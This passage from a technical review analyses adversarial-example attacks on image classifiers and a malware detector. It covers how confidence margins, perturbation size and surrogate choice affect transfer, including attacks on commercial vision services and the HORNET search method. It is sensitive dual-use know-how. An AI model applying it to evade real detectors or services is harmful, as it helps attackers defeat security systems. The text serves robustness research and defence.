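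*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a model that is easy to compress may also be easy to attack. A layer's singular values measure how much it stretches its input in different directions. Suppose one layer has singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 1.9, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.36. Both sets of squares sum to about 4. A developer can drop the second layer's three small values with little loss, but an attacker can find a direction in which that layer amplifies a perturbation 1.9 times.

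Barsbey and colleagues prove upper bounds that relate the structure that makes a network compressible to the network's sensitivity, and report that the weakness persists under adversarial training. The weakness comes from this structure, so a model can have it before being compressed.

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020) uses formal verification to show that a quantized network's robustness does not consistently rise or fall as the number of bits increases. A test at one precision therefore cannot replace a test at another.

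### What extra confidence costs in malware

Malware developers have reason to want a margin, because security companies update their detectors. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) compared two goals for evading an Android malware detector. The low-confidence attack stopped once the detector classified the app as benign, while the high-confidence attack continued until the app's score was well inside the benign range. They tested both attacks on a linear classifier and on a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them.

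The modified apps had to remain working malware, so the researchers measured modifications by the number of features added rather than by how visible pixel changes were. The high-confidence attack required more added features. Each further point of margin also tends to require more additions than the last, as a simple linear example shows. Suppose an app has a malware score of 3, and the available additions lower it by 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first three take the score to −0.1, just inside the benign class. Reaching −1.5 takes all four of the others, because the attacker has already used the most effective ones.

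The study tested its apps only on the detectors they were built to evade. It therefore measures what it takes to gain extra confidence, but not how much longer the apps would have escaped detection after the detectors were updated.

### Recognising a copied model

In model fingerprinting, this survival helps a model's owner detect copies. The owner chooses a set of inputs, records the model's answers and later sends the same inputs to a suspect model. If enough answers match, the owner has evidence of copying. A thief may have fine-tuned, pruned or quantized the copy, so the answers need to survive those changes. They must also be unlikely to match the answers of an independently trained model.

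Cao, Jia and Gong's *IPGuard* uses inputs near the decision boundary, where independently trained models are likely to disagree. Its parameter k sets the minimum margin by which the chosen class's logit must exceed every other logit, much as κ does in a Carlini-Wagner attack. Raising k moves the inputs deeper into that class, which makes their labels less specific to the owner's model but more likely to survive changes to that model.

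The table shows the trade-off in the linear example. The fingerprint input is made by moving the original input directly against the owner's weight vector. The three suspect models have weight vectors turned by 8°, 26° and 60° from the owner's, and all give the original input a score of 20.

| Margin on the owner's model | Distance moved | Lightly modified copy (8°) | Heavily modified copy (26°) | Unrelated model (60°) |
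|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.08 | match | no match | no match |
| 10 | 6 | match | match | no match |
| 25 | 9 | match | match | match |

With the smallest margin, the test misses the heavily modified copy, and with the largest, it wrongly identifies the unrelated model as a copy. A margin of 10 separates the copies from the unrelated model, but an owner would have to find a suitable value by testing both modified copies and independent models. As with κ, the value would not carry over to a model with differently scaled logits.

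Peng, Li and colleagues argue in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) that individual adversarial examples describe only small parts of a model's decision boundary, so they may fail when copying the model moves those parts. They report that the performance of Cao and colleagues' method varies across architectures. They also consider a thief who trains a new network on the outputs of the owner's model, which can move the boundary more than light fine-tuning does.

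Their alternative adds one of the owner's universal perturbations to inputs chosen from across the training data and records the suspect model's outputs before and after. A separate network converts these outputs into a similarity score. It learns from examples of copied models and of independent models trained on the same data, so the owner has to train both kinds in advance. Peng and colleagues report identifying copied models with more than 99.99% confidence using 20 fingerprints, and found that the method still worked after thieves modified the copies.

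## How confidence affects transfer to independently trained models

An independently trained model shares no weights with the surrogate, so its decision boundary can differ far more than that of a pruned or quantized copy. Examples that barely cross the surrogate's boundary rarely fool an independently trained model. In experiments on small images, raising the confidence parameter κ increased the transfer rate from a few per cent to nearly 100%. But a higher κ also means a larger perturbation, and most experiments do not separate the effect of confidence from that of perturbation size.

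### Raising κ on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training images in half and trained one network on each half. They crafted ℓ2 adversarial examples on one network, with the confidence parameter κ between 0 and 40, and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20.

They then replaced the second network with a defensively distilled one. This is the defence whose very large logits stall attacks based on cross-entropy. Its full procedure has four steps:

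1. Train a "teacher" network, dividing its logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same size on the soft labels, again dividing its logits by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

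The soft labels should keep the second network from overfitting its training data. In the original tests on MNIST, raising the temperature T from 1 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 distance to a targeted adversarial example was 2.2 on the distilled network and 1.76 on an ordinary one, but this distance had almost no correlation with T.

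A transfer attack avoids hidden gradients because the attacker needs gradients only from the ordinary network. Transfer to the distilled network also reached 100%, but at κ = 40 instead of 20. The distilled network's large logits cannot explain the difference, since multiplying a target's logits by a constant leaves its predictions unchanged. For some images, the distilled network's decision boundary must lie farther along the direction of the attack. Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence has to block transfer as well as direct attacks, or an attacker will craft examples on an easier model.

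Their curves show that an attacker can get near-complete transfer between small MNIST networks by raising κ. The cause could be the extra confidence or the larger perturbation, because the curves plot success against κ and not against perturbation size.

### The same κ on different networks

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) compared the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 and κ = 30 with *DeepFool* and PGD. For each architecture, they trained ten networks from different random starts and tested adversarial examples generated on each network against the other nine. They did this with two training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. The table shows the results for ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, with PGD limited to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

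| Attack | SGD: ℓ2 size | SGD: transfer rate | Adam: ℓ2 size | Adam: transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% | 0.14 | 3.1% |
| *DeepFool* | 0.41 | 5.5% | 0.28 | 3.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% | 0.27 | 25.1% |
| PGD | 1.41 | 89.9% | 1.43 | 98.2% |

Both minimum-modification attacks almost never transferred, even though the networks in each pair had the same architecture and training images. *DeepFool*'s transfer rates are far below the 60% that Zhao and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights. One likely reason is that Ravikumar and colleagues counted only images that both networks originally classified correctly, so they did not count ordinary errors as transfer.

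Raising κ from 0 to 30 increased transfer much more on the SGD networks than on the Adam networks, possibly because it enlarged the perturbations more. It added 0.81 units of ℓ2 distance on the SGD networks and only 0.12 on the Adam networks, where the margin grew more than six times as fast per unit of distance. The margin may have grown more slowly on the SGD networks because their training included weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights, and so usually its logits, small.

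Tests between the two kinds of network support this explanation. Examples with κ = 30 transferred 88.3% of the time from SGD networks to Adam networks, but only 14.9% in the other direction. PGD examples, whose perturbation size does not depend on the scale of the logits, transferred more than 90% of the time both ways. Attacks on the Adam networks could therefore find directions that also worked on the SGD networks, but an attack that stopped at κ = 30 did not move far enough along them.

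Perturbation size does not fully explain transfer either. At κ = 30, perturbations were larger on Adam-trained VGG11 networks with batch normalisation than on Adam-trained ResNets (0.46 versus 0.27), yet only 8.5% of the VGG11 examples transferred.

Transfer was also lower on ImageNet, particularly for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Targets that rounded their input pixels to one or two bits resisted both PGD and the κ = 30 attack. Ravikumar and colleagues advise against using *DeepFool* for transfer attacks, because raising the confidence of its examples would defeat its purpose of finding a small change.

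### An adversarially trained target

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, chose a harder MNIST target. Mądry and colleagues had trained this network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The surrogates were undefended networks of the same architecture, and the attack, called EAD, adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

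> minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f is the loss, which stops improving once the logit margin reaches κ. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack, while a positive β favours larger changes to fewer pixels. The largest value tested, β = 0.01, worked best. The table shows transfer rates for examples crafted on three surrogates at once, with the average ℓ2 size of the successful examples in brackets.

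| κ | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | EAD, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | EAD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% (1.70) | 39.9% (2.64) | 1.1% (2.48) | 27.4% (3.21) |
| 30 | 71.3% (3.70) | 94.5% (4.19) | 69.4% (4.86) | 85.8% (5.18) |
| 50 | 99.1% (5.60) | 99.6% (5.84) | 92.9% (8.04) | 98.5% (7.71) |
| 70 | 99.0% (8.10) | 99.8% (7.72) | 34.8% (10.88) | 67.2% (10.36) |

Confidence again made a large difference, but the perturbations also became very large. The network had trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, which give an ℓ2 size of at most 8.4 across all 784 pixels. The targeted perturbations at κ = 50 were nearly that large. They also exceeded the per-pixel limit, since their largest single change averaged almost 1, the whole range from black to white. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's examples nevertheless look much less distorted than PGD's, which cover the whole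 image in visible noise.

With three surrogates, targeted success fell sharply between κ = 50 and κ = 70, possibly because the attack often could not reach a margin of 70 on all three while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. With a single surrogate, the Carlini-Wagner attack's targeted success rose over the same range, from 51.5% to 75.8%. If κ is too high for the attack to reach, the attacker can end up with no example.

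At κ = 10, EAD's examples transferred about eight times as often as the Carlini-Wagner attack's in the untargeted test. EAD's changes were larger in ℓ2 norm but smaller in ℓ1 norm (19.2 versus 23.2), so neither attack made larger changes by both measures. EAD may have transferred more often because the target model had been trained on small changes to many pixels but not on large changes to a few.

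### Four commercial services

A company's image-recognition service is a more realistic target because the attacker knows neither its architecture nor its training data. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao and colleagues crafted 36,000 adversarial examples using 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack, and sent them to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The main task was to recognise objects from ten ImageNet classes.

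These services return several labels with confidence scores, and the labels do not match ImageNet's. Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each class and counted an example as misclassified if none of these labels scored above a threshold. Averaged over the attacks on ResNet surrogates, the misclassification rate was 23% on Google, 19% on Baidu, 7% on AWS and 6% on Aliyun. They caution against using these figures to rank the services.

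To test the effect of confidence, they measured each example's logit margin on its surrogate, regardless of which attack had produced the example. They grouped the margins into five levels and fitted a straight line relating the level to the relative success rate. They then did the same with the gap between the top two softmax probabilities.

| Measure of confidence | Slope per level | 95% interval | p-value | Adjusted R² |
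|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin (raw κ) | 0.005 | −0.005 to 0.015 | 0.303 | 0.653 |
| Softmax gap | 0.010 | 0.004 to 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.821 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if confidence and success were unrelated. Mao and colleagues conclude that the softmax gap is a good measure of confidence for transfer attacks and that raw κ is not a good measure or a good tool.

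The softmax gap fit the data better, but the evidence against raw κ is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The p-value of 0.303 does not rule out an effect, and the interval for raw κ includes 0.010, the slope for the softmax gap. The analysis also pooled examples from surrogates whose logits may have had very different scales, which would make their raw margins hard to compare. This problem does not arise when an attacker raises κ on a single surrogate.

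The softmax gap's success also provides little evidence about high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 0.8 corresponds to a logit margin of only 2.2. If the five levels were equally wide, every example with a margin above 2.2 would fall into the top level. The result would then show that examples clearly past the boundary transfer better than those just over it, but not whether κ = 40 transfers better than κ = 10.

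Mao and colleagues directly tested very high margins by running the Carlini-Wagner attack with different values of κ on four surrogates. For one surrogate, raising κ from 60 to 200 did not improve success on AWS. It also produced about a quarter fewer adversarial examples, because the attack had a fixed number of iterations and could not always reach the margin.

This does not contradict the gains on MNIST, which had levelled off by κ = 20 or 40. Even going by the softmax gap, we would expect no improvement here, because the gap saturates long before a margin of 60. Transfer success levelled off near 100% between two MNIST networks, but lower on AWS, where a large margin did not ensure success.

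The study's main comparison of attacks does not establish how confidence affects transfer, because it set κ to 0 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack and *DeepFool* were among the worst at causing misclassification, and FGSM was among the best. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a larger κ might have suited an attacker better. They also note that most of their results are correlations, and that their p-values assume normally distributed errors, an assumption the data did not quite meet. The services have probably changed since the study, because Amazon said at the time that its system kept learning from new data.

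### Larger perturbations transfer better

On all four services, the correlation between ℓ2 size and misclassification rate was above 0.8. For ℓ∞ size it was at most 0.41, and it became slightly negative after Mao and colleagues controlled for ℓ2 size.

They then ran an experiment without gradients. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, which gives the largest possible ℓ2 size for that ℓ∞ limit, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. Google misclassified 39% of the resulting images, Baidu 37%, Aliyun 25% and AWS 17%. All four rates were well above the averages for the study's attacks.

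Random noise can cause many errors without a search for a high margin. But noise of this size may just make an image harder to recognise, and a trial counted as a success whenever the correct label dropped below the threshold. The experiment shows that size matters, but it doesn't show that size is the only reason optimised perturbations transfer.

Perturbation size may also explain part of the poor transfer of iterative FGSM, which researchers usually attribute to overfitting. Zhang and colleagues point out that the step size is usually the budget divided by the number of iterations. A pixel then reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

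Zhang and colleagues varied the step size and the number of iterations separately, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Transfer improved with more iterations at a fixed step size, and with larger steps at a fixed number of iterations. It was strongly correlated with the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. But size cannot be the only factor, because with enough iterations, iterative FGSM transferred better than single-step FGSM, which already changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed.

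In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) came closer to holding confidence fixed while changing perturbation size. They ran seven gradient attacks on four ImageNet surrogates and tested the examples on nine other models. All the attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 16, but PGD typically changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 7, compared with about 12 for versions with momentum.

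In one experiment, every attack stopped at the same surrogate loss, so the resulting examples had similar confidence on the surrogate. The attacks with larger perturbations were generally more likely to fool other models. Adding a term to the loss that made the perturbations larger, while still stopping at the same value of the original loss, improved transfer in every case.

The choice of images can also create a link between confidence and transfer. Mao and colleagues found that attacks transferred at least as well, and usually better, when they started from images the surrogate already misclassified. Under a fixed budget, images near the decision boundary also tend to reach the highest margins. A study that pools many images could therefore find a correlation between margin and transfer simply because some images are easy for every model to misclassify.

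### What remains at equal size

Holding size fixed while varying confidence is harder because, for one image on one surrogate, an exact attack always needs a larger perturbation to reach a higher margin. Two perturbations of the same size can have different margins only if they point in different directions. Comparing them therefore tests whether a direction that works better on the surrogate also works better on the target.

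When Chen and colleagues stopped all seven attacks at a root mean square change of 15, almost all of them transferred equally well from any given surrogate. This suggests that much of the apparent advantage of some attacks comes from making larger changes. But 15 is close to the maximum of 16, so most pixels must have been near their limits, and the attacks could differ mainly in whether they raised or lowered each pixel. A smaller size would have left more room for differences. Chen and colleagues also did not deliberately vary the margin at this size.

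On the Adam ResNets in *TREND*, adversarial examples made with κ = 30 transferred about seven times as often as *DeepFool* examples of nearly the same size. The transfer rates were 25.1% and 3.7%, and the average perturbation sizes were 0.27 and 0.28. *DeepFool* used about twice the distance that the κ = 0 attack needed to reach the boundary, whereas the κ = 30 attack reached a high margin with slightly less distance than *DeepFool*. The direction that was more efficient on the surrogate was also more effective on the target. The comparison uses averages from two different attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of the margin, but size cannot explain the difference in transfer.

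Sharma and Chen's results show that a lower margin can accompany better transfer. The table gives their results for the Carlini-Wagner attack with one surrogate and with three.

| Goal | Surrogates | κ | Average ℓ2 size | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 | 50 | 3.87 | 46.9% |
| Untargeted | 3 | 30 | 3.70 | 71.3% |
| Targeted | 1 | 50 | 5.46 | 51.5% |
| Targeted | 3 | 30 | 4.86 | 69.4% |

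With three surrogates, the examples had lower margins and smaller perturbations, yet they transferred more often. An example that must work on three networks cannot depend on a feature peculiar to one of them. EAD's targeted transfer rate was 67.2%, compared with 51.5% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, when both used one surrogate, κ = 50 and perturbations of almost the same ℓ2 size.

κ is a useful control for a single attack on a single surrogate, because raising it moves the example farther in much the same direction. It is a poor way to compare different attacks or surrogates, because the gradients of the surrogate and the target may align better in one case than in another. A fair comparison needs to account for perturbation size, for example by looking for the smallest perturbation that still transfers, as *HORNET* does.

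### When the target must give a chosen answer

Targeted transfer succeeds only if the target model predicts the same wrong class that the attacker chose for the surrogate. This is usually much harder than untargeted transfer because the perturbation has to raise one particular class above all the others in both models.

Mao and colleagues measured how often a service returned the same wrong class as the surrogate. For ResNet surrogates, the average was about 10% on Google and Aliyun, 4% on AWS and 3% on Baidu. These rates are not strictly comparable with the misclassification rates, because a service can return both the right label and the wrong one. Using a surrogate pretrained on all of ImageNet lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 percentage points and raised the rate of matching wrong labels by about the same amount.

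Continuing to optimise after the surrogate has made an error appears to help targeted transfer more. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well examples made with their three losses transferred. Relative cross-entropy is the loss that pushed the correct class to last place on ResNet-50 every time. The table adds the results of the same untargeted attacks on DenseNet121, with ranks from 1 (highest) to 1,000.

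| Loss | Rank on the surrogate | Rank on the target | Examples that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 390 | 15 | 76.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 34 | 75.4% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 1,000 | 72 | 75.8% |

The attacks that pushed the correct class further down the surrogate's ranking also pushed it further down the target's. But this hardly affected the share of examples that fooled the target, because an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the correct class falls to second place.

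Zhang and colleagues found that replacing cross-entropy with relative cross-entropy raised the transfer rate of targeted attacks between the same two networks from 0.5% to 3.9%. When both attacks also used momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients, the same replacement raised the rate from 38.2% to 70.2%. Relative cross-entropy keeps its gradient where ordinary cross-entropy saturates, so these gains are consistent with the idea that extra confidence improves transfer. The experiment fixed only the ℓ∞ budget, so the perturbations may still have differed in ℓ2 size.

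### Transfer in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many transfer attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their targets included the vision transformers ViT and Swin, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. The table shows how often each model misclassified the examples from untargeted attacks.

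| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

MEF looks for examples whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss on the surrogate, so a slightly different model is likely to make the same error. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. Four of the five attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time, but their success on ViT ranged from 7.5% to 90.6%. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of transfer. FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the surrogate.

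Wang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of iterative FGSM to overfitting, but their settings, ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, also tend to produce small perturbations. With 20 larger steps and the same ℓ∞ budget, Zhang and colleagues measured 76.4% transfer from ResNet-50 to a version of VGG-16, compared with 36.5% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The two studies used different versions of the networks, and Wang and colleagues note that newer ResNet weights are more robust, so step size may not explain the whole gap. The benchmark equalises only ℓ∞ size, so it is unclear how much of the newer attacks' advantage comes from larger ℓ2 perturbations.

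Attacks can also transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. TGR, an attack that adjusts the gradients inside ViT, fooled VGG-16 on 80.3% of images and Swin on 75.1%. The numerical tests cover only image classifiers, but the accompanying review also discusses vision-language models. Attacks on these models are often designed to disrupt the shared representation that lets a model match an image to a description.

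Targeted transfer was still harder, even though the attacks ran for 300 iterations instead of ten. L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, had the highest average success rate. It produced the chosen class on 80.5% of images for VGG-16, 84.3% for Swin and 41.5% for ViT, but only 0.2% for an adversarially trained model. OPS reached 45.2% on that model but only 13.0% on ViT, so no attack was best on every target.

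The benchmark also includes the targeted attack from *Logit Margin Matters*, which changes the loss so that the chosen class's margin keeps growing. Its success rate was 56.5% on the surrogate, 21.9% on VGG-16 and 1.6% on ViT. Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes internal features of unaltered images into the example while optimising it, reached 99.1%, 54.2% and 21.6% on the same models. The margin attack's weaker result on the surrogate explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it, since its success rate fell proportionally much more between the surrogate and ViT.

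## Finding the smallest change that still transfers

An example that stops at the surrogate's boundary usually fails on another model, while one that spends a large fixed budget may go much farther than the target requires. An attacker who wants the change to stay hard to notice needs something in between:

> minimise ‖δ‖ₚ
> subject to: the target misclassifies x + δ, and δ comes from an attack on the surrogate

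Without the surrogate constraint, this is the ordinary minimum-modification problem on the target, and its solution has size d*. The constraint limits δ to perturbations derived from the surrogate, so the smallest transferable distance is never below d*. In the linear example, the distance doubled from 4 to 8 when the surrogate's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the target's.

### How the surrogate and the number of queries set the distance

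An attacker who can query the target and see its predicted labels can correct for a poor surrogate. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, start with a direction in which moving the input eventually makes the target misclassify it, and use binary search to find the distance at which the label changes. They then look for a small change in direction that shortens this distance, trying both random changes and changes based on surrogates' gradients. The attack measures how much each surrogate's gradient helps and weights it accordingly.

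The table shows the average ℓ2 distance over 1,000 ImageNet images. The first row is a related attack that uses no surrogate.

| Surrogates | ResNet-101, 1,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 queries | Swin, 1,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 4.8 | 86.4 | 9.9 |
| One | 18.4 | 2.2 | 69.4 | 9.6 |
| Two | 17.4 | 2.0 | 41.2 | 4.9 |
| Five | 15.6 | 1.6 | 37.7 | 2.6 |

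On Swin with five surrogates, the distance falls from 37.7 to 2.6 as the number of queries grows. The root mean square change in pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 255, falls from about 25 to less than 2. The choice of surrogate also matters. The first surrogate was apparently ResNet-50 for both targets. It halved the distance on ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, but after 10,000 queries it had barely reduced the distance on Swin, a transformer. Adding a second surrogate, apparently another transformer, halved the distance on Swin.

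With enough queries, this kind of attack approaches the smallest change that fools the target, and the surrogates mostly save time. The methods below use few queries or none, so they depend much more on the surrogate.

### Choosing a budget without asking the target

Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm*, assume that the attacker cannot query the target at all. They divide the available models into a training group, on which they craft the example, and a validation group, which stands in for the target. The method works as follows:

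1. Run a fixed-budget attack on the training group with an ℓ∞ budget of 4, on the scale from 0 to 255.
2. Stop if the validation group gives the correct class a probability below a threshold η.
3. Otherwise, raise the budget by 4 and continue from the current example, up to a budget of 20.

Like κ, the threshold η sets how confident the error must be, but it applies to models that the attack did not optimise against. This guards against overfitting to the training group. As Liu and colleagues raised η, the attack could stop at a less confident error, and fewer examples transferred.

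Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images, with three models in each group and a seventh as the target. Their strongest fixed-budget attack transferred 63.9% of the time, and the same attack inside the budget search transferred 69.4%. The search also made smaller changes to the images, typically 7.4 compared with 8.7 for the fixed budget. These sizes are derived from the researchers' scores, which average 1/size over the successful examples. The search does better because it makes smaller changes to images that are easy to push across the boundary and larger changes to the others.

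Both figures come from the settings that scored best on the target, which a real attacker could not have identified in advance. The search also depends on how the attacker divides the models, since swapping the two groups changed the transfer rate a lot. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) therefore proposes a rule for dividing them that favours variety within each group and penalises similarity between the groups. The paper also applies the search to changes in an image's style, which the usual norms do not measure well. The approach won a 2021 competition with 1,559 teams. Entrants had no access to the defended models, and human referees judged image quality.

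### HORNET's search

HORNET, which Wu and colleagues published in April 2026, uses the target itself instead of a validation group. It runs a fixed-budget attack on the surrogate and tries the result on the target. If the target's prediction is still correct, HORNET doubles the budget and runs the attack again. After the first success, it repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest budget known to fail and the smallest known to work. Cinà and colleagues used the same search in AttackBench, but HORNET checks for success on a different model from the one it runs the attack on.

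Suppose the smallest perturbation that makes the target model misclassify an image has size 6/255, but perturbations computed on the surrogate fool the target only when they are 10.7/255 or larger. The surrogate misclassifies the image at 1/255.

| Query | Budget (× 1/255) | Target's answer | Remaining range (× 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | correct | above 1 |
| 2 | 2 | correct | above 2 |
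| 3 | 4 | correct | above 4 |
| 4 | 8 | correct | above 8 |
| 5 | 16 | wrong | 8 to 16 |
| 6 | 12 | wrong | 8 to 12 |
| 7 | 10 | correct | 10 to 12 |
| 8 | 11 | wrong | 10 to 11 |

After eight queries, HORNET returns the example with a budget of 11/255. More queries would bring the budget closer to 10.7/255, but not down to 6/255, because the perturbations still come from the surrogate. The result lies far past the surrogate's boundary, so it is a high-confidence example for that model. In effect, the search picks a separate confidence level for each image and goes no higher than needed to fool the target.

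The halving search assumes that if one budget works, every larger one does too. This may not hold for transfer, because each test reruns the attack and may perturb the input in a different direction. If an example at 6/255 transferred but the one at 8/255 did not, the search would miss the smaller one.

### What the success rates compare

Wu and colleagues combined HORNET with 41 implementations of fixed-budget attacks under all four norms. They tested 42 pairs of surrogate and target on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, with up to 20 queries to the target per image. Their main comparison uses the ℓ∞ norm and an undefended CIFAR-10 network as the surrogate. The four defended targets are a network with certified robustness; CCAT, which was trained to lose confidence away from the data; a network that masks its gradients through an unusual activation function; and a network that combines adversarial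 training with generated images.

| Attack | Surrogate itself | Certified | CCAT | Masked gradients | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 100% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| FAB | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| FMN | 100% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Trust Region | 100% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| *DeepFool* | 100% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
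| PGD with stepped budgets | 100% | 66.8% | 99.9% | 59.0% | 74.9% |
| PGD with HORNET | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |

The first six rows confirm that minimal examples rarely transfer, but the gap between them and HORNET does not isolate the effect of confidence. Each of the six attacks produces one example without information about the target, while HORNET can try 20 and succeeds if any of them works. HORNET can also enlarge the perturbation up to a budget of 1, the whole range from black to white.

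The six attacks changed images so little that they would have failed on the adversarially trained target for that reason alone. Their median perturbations were 0.003 to 0.005, or about 1/255. The target comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which reports that networks with the same architecture keep 63% to 67% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Even an attack with full access to such a network would have achieved little with changes of 1/255. There is a hint of the same effect among the six attacks, since the three with median perturbations of 0.005 fooled CCAT on 1.6% to 5.6% of images, and the three with 0.003 on at most 0.8%.

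A fairer test would give the minimum-modification attacks the same 20 queries to the target and the same maximum perturbation size. They could use the queries to lengthen each minimal perturbation along its own direction until the target misclassifies the input, or to raise κ step by step in the Carlini-Wagner attack. In the linear example, this would produce exactly the perturbation that HORNET finds. In a neural network the directions could differ, and any remaining advantage for HORNET would show that high-confidence attacks find better directions for transfer.

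The row with stepped budgets is Wu and colleagues' version of the 2021 method. Unlike the original, it queries the target, and it raises the budget in steps of 0.02 up to a limit of 0.3. HORNET's higher success rates therefore come partly from its higher limit and partly from its search.

The stronger attack on the surrogate was not always the better choice inside HORNET. APGD found smaller perturbations than PGD on the surrogate, but across the CIFAR-10 pairs under ℓ∞, PGD had the best optimality score in 48% of cases, APGD in 33%, and the single-step method FGSM in about 12%. On ImageNet, APGD was best in 85% of cases.

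### How large the perturbations were

If an attack may change every pixel from black to white, its success rate means little without the perturbation's size. For the adversarially trained target, Wu and colleagues report a median perturbation of 0.240 for PGD with stepped budgets, nearly eight times the usual budget of 8/255. The median for FGSM was lower, at 0.180, perhaps because FGSM uses more of each budget.

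HORNET's reported medians for the same target are 0.005 with PGD and 0.003 with APGD. These cannot plausibly be distances at which the target errs, because examples from an undefended surrogate would then fool it on half the images at less than a sixth of the perturbation budget at which AutoAttack, with full access, fails on most of them. They also nearly equal the medians of 0.004 and 0.003 on the surrogate itself, so they may be distances to the surrogate's boundary entered in the wrong column. Until someone corrects or reproduces them, the experiment shows that HORNET's examples transfer but gives no reliable figure for their size on this target.

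The optimality scores do not fill the gap, because the best curve in each transfer test comes only from attacks on the same surrogate.

Wu and colleagues also report that success and perturbation size hardly improve after five to seven queries. That is plausible, since repeated doubling takes the budget from 1/255 to 64/255 in seven queries. Computation may matter more than the number of queries, because each query requires another complete run of the attack.

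### Several surrogates and two harder targets

Two other CIFAR-10 targets were harder to attack. One uses randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it, and the other cleans up each image before classifying it. For each, Wu and colleagues also attacked every available source model except the target and kept the smallest example that transferred. The table shows HORNET's success rates with PGD.

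| Target and norm | One surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, ℓ2 | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Smoothed, ℓ∞ | 69.5% | 99.3% |
| Purified, ℓ2 | 57.3% | 80.6% |
| Purified, ℓ∞ | 53.5% | 98.6% |

Some of this gain comes from having more attempts, because each surrogate contributes its own examples and the attacker keeps the best. The gain still matters in practice, since an attacker can download many models. On ImageNet, using several surrogates raised APGD's success rate against a robust transformer from 74.7% to 99.2% under ℓ2, and from 10.3% to 54.4% under ℓ1.

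The failures with one surrogate are not evidence of robustness. HORNET's maximum budget allows any image, so a failure means only that the attack on this surrogate never found a change that works. Some successes may also be misleading, because a smoothed classifier's predictions vary near the boundary, and a search that keeps its smallest success will tend to keep one that occurred by chance.

### What the distance tells a defender

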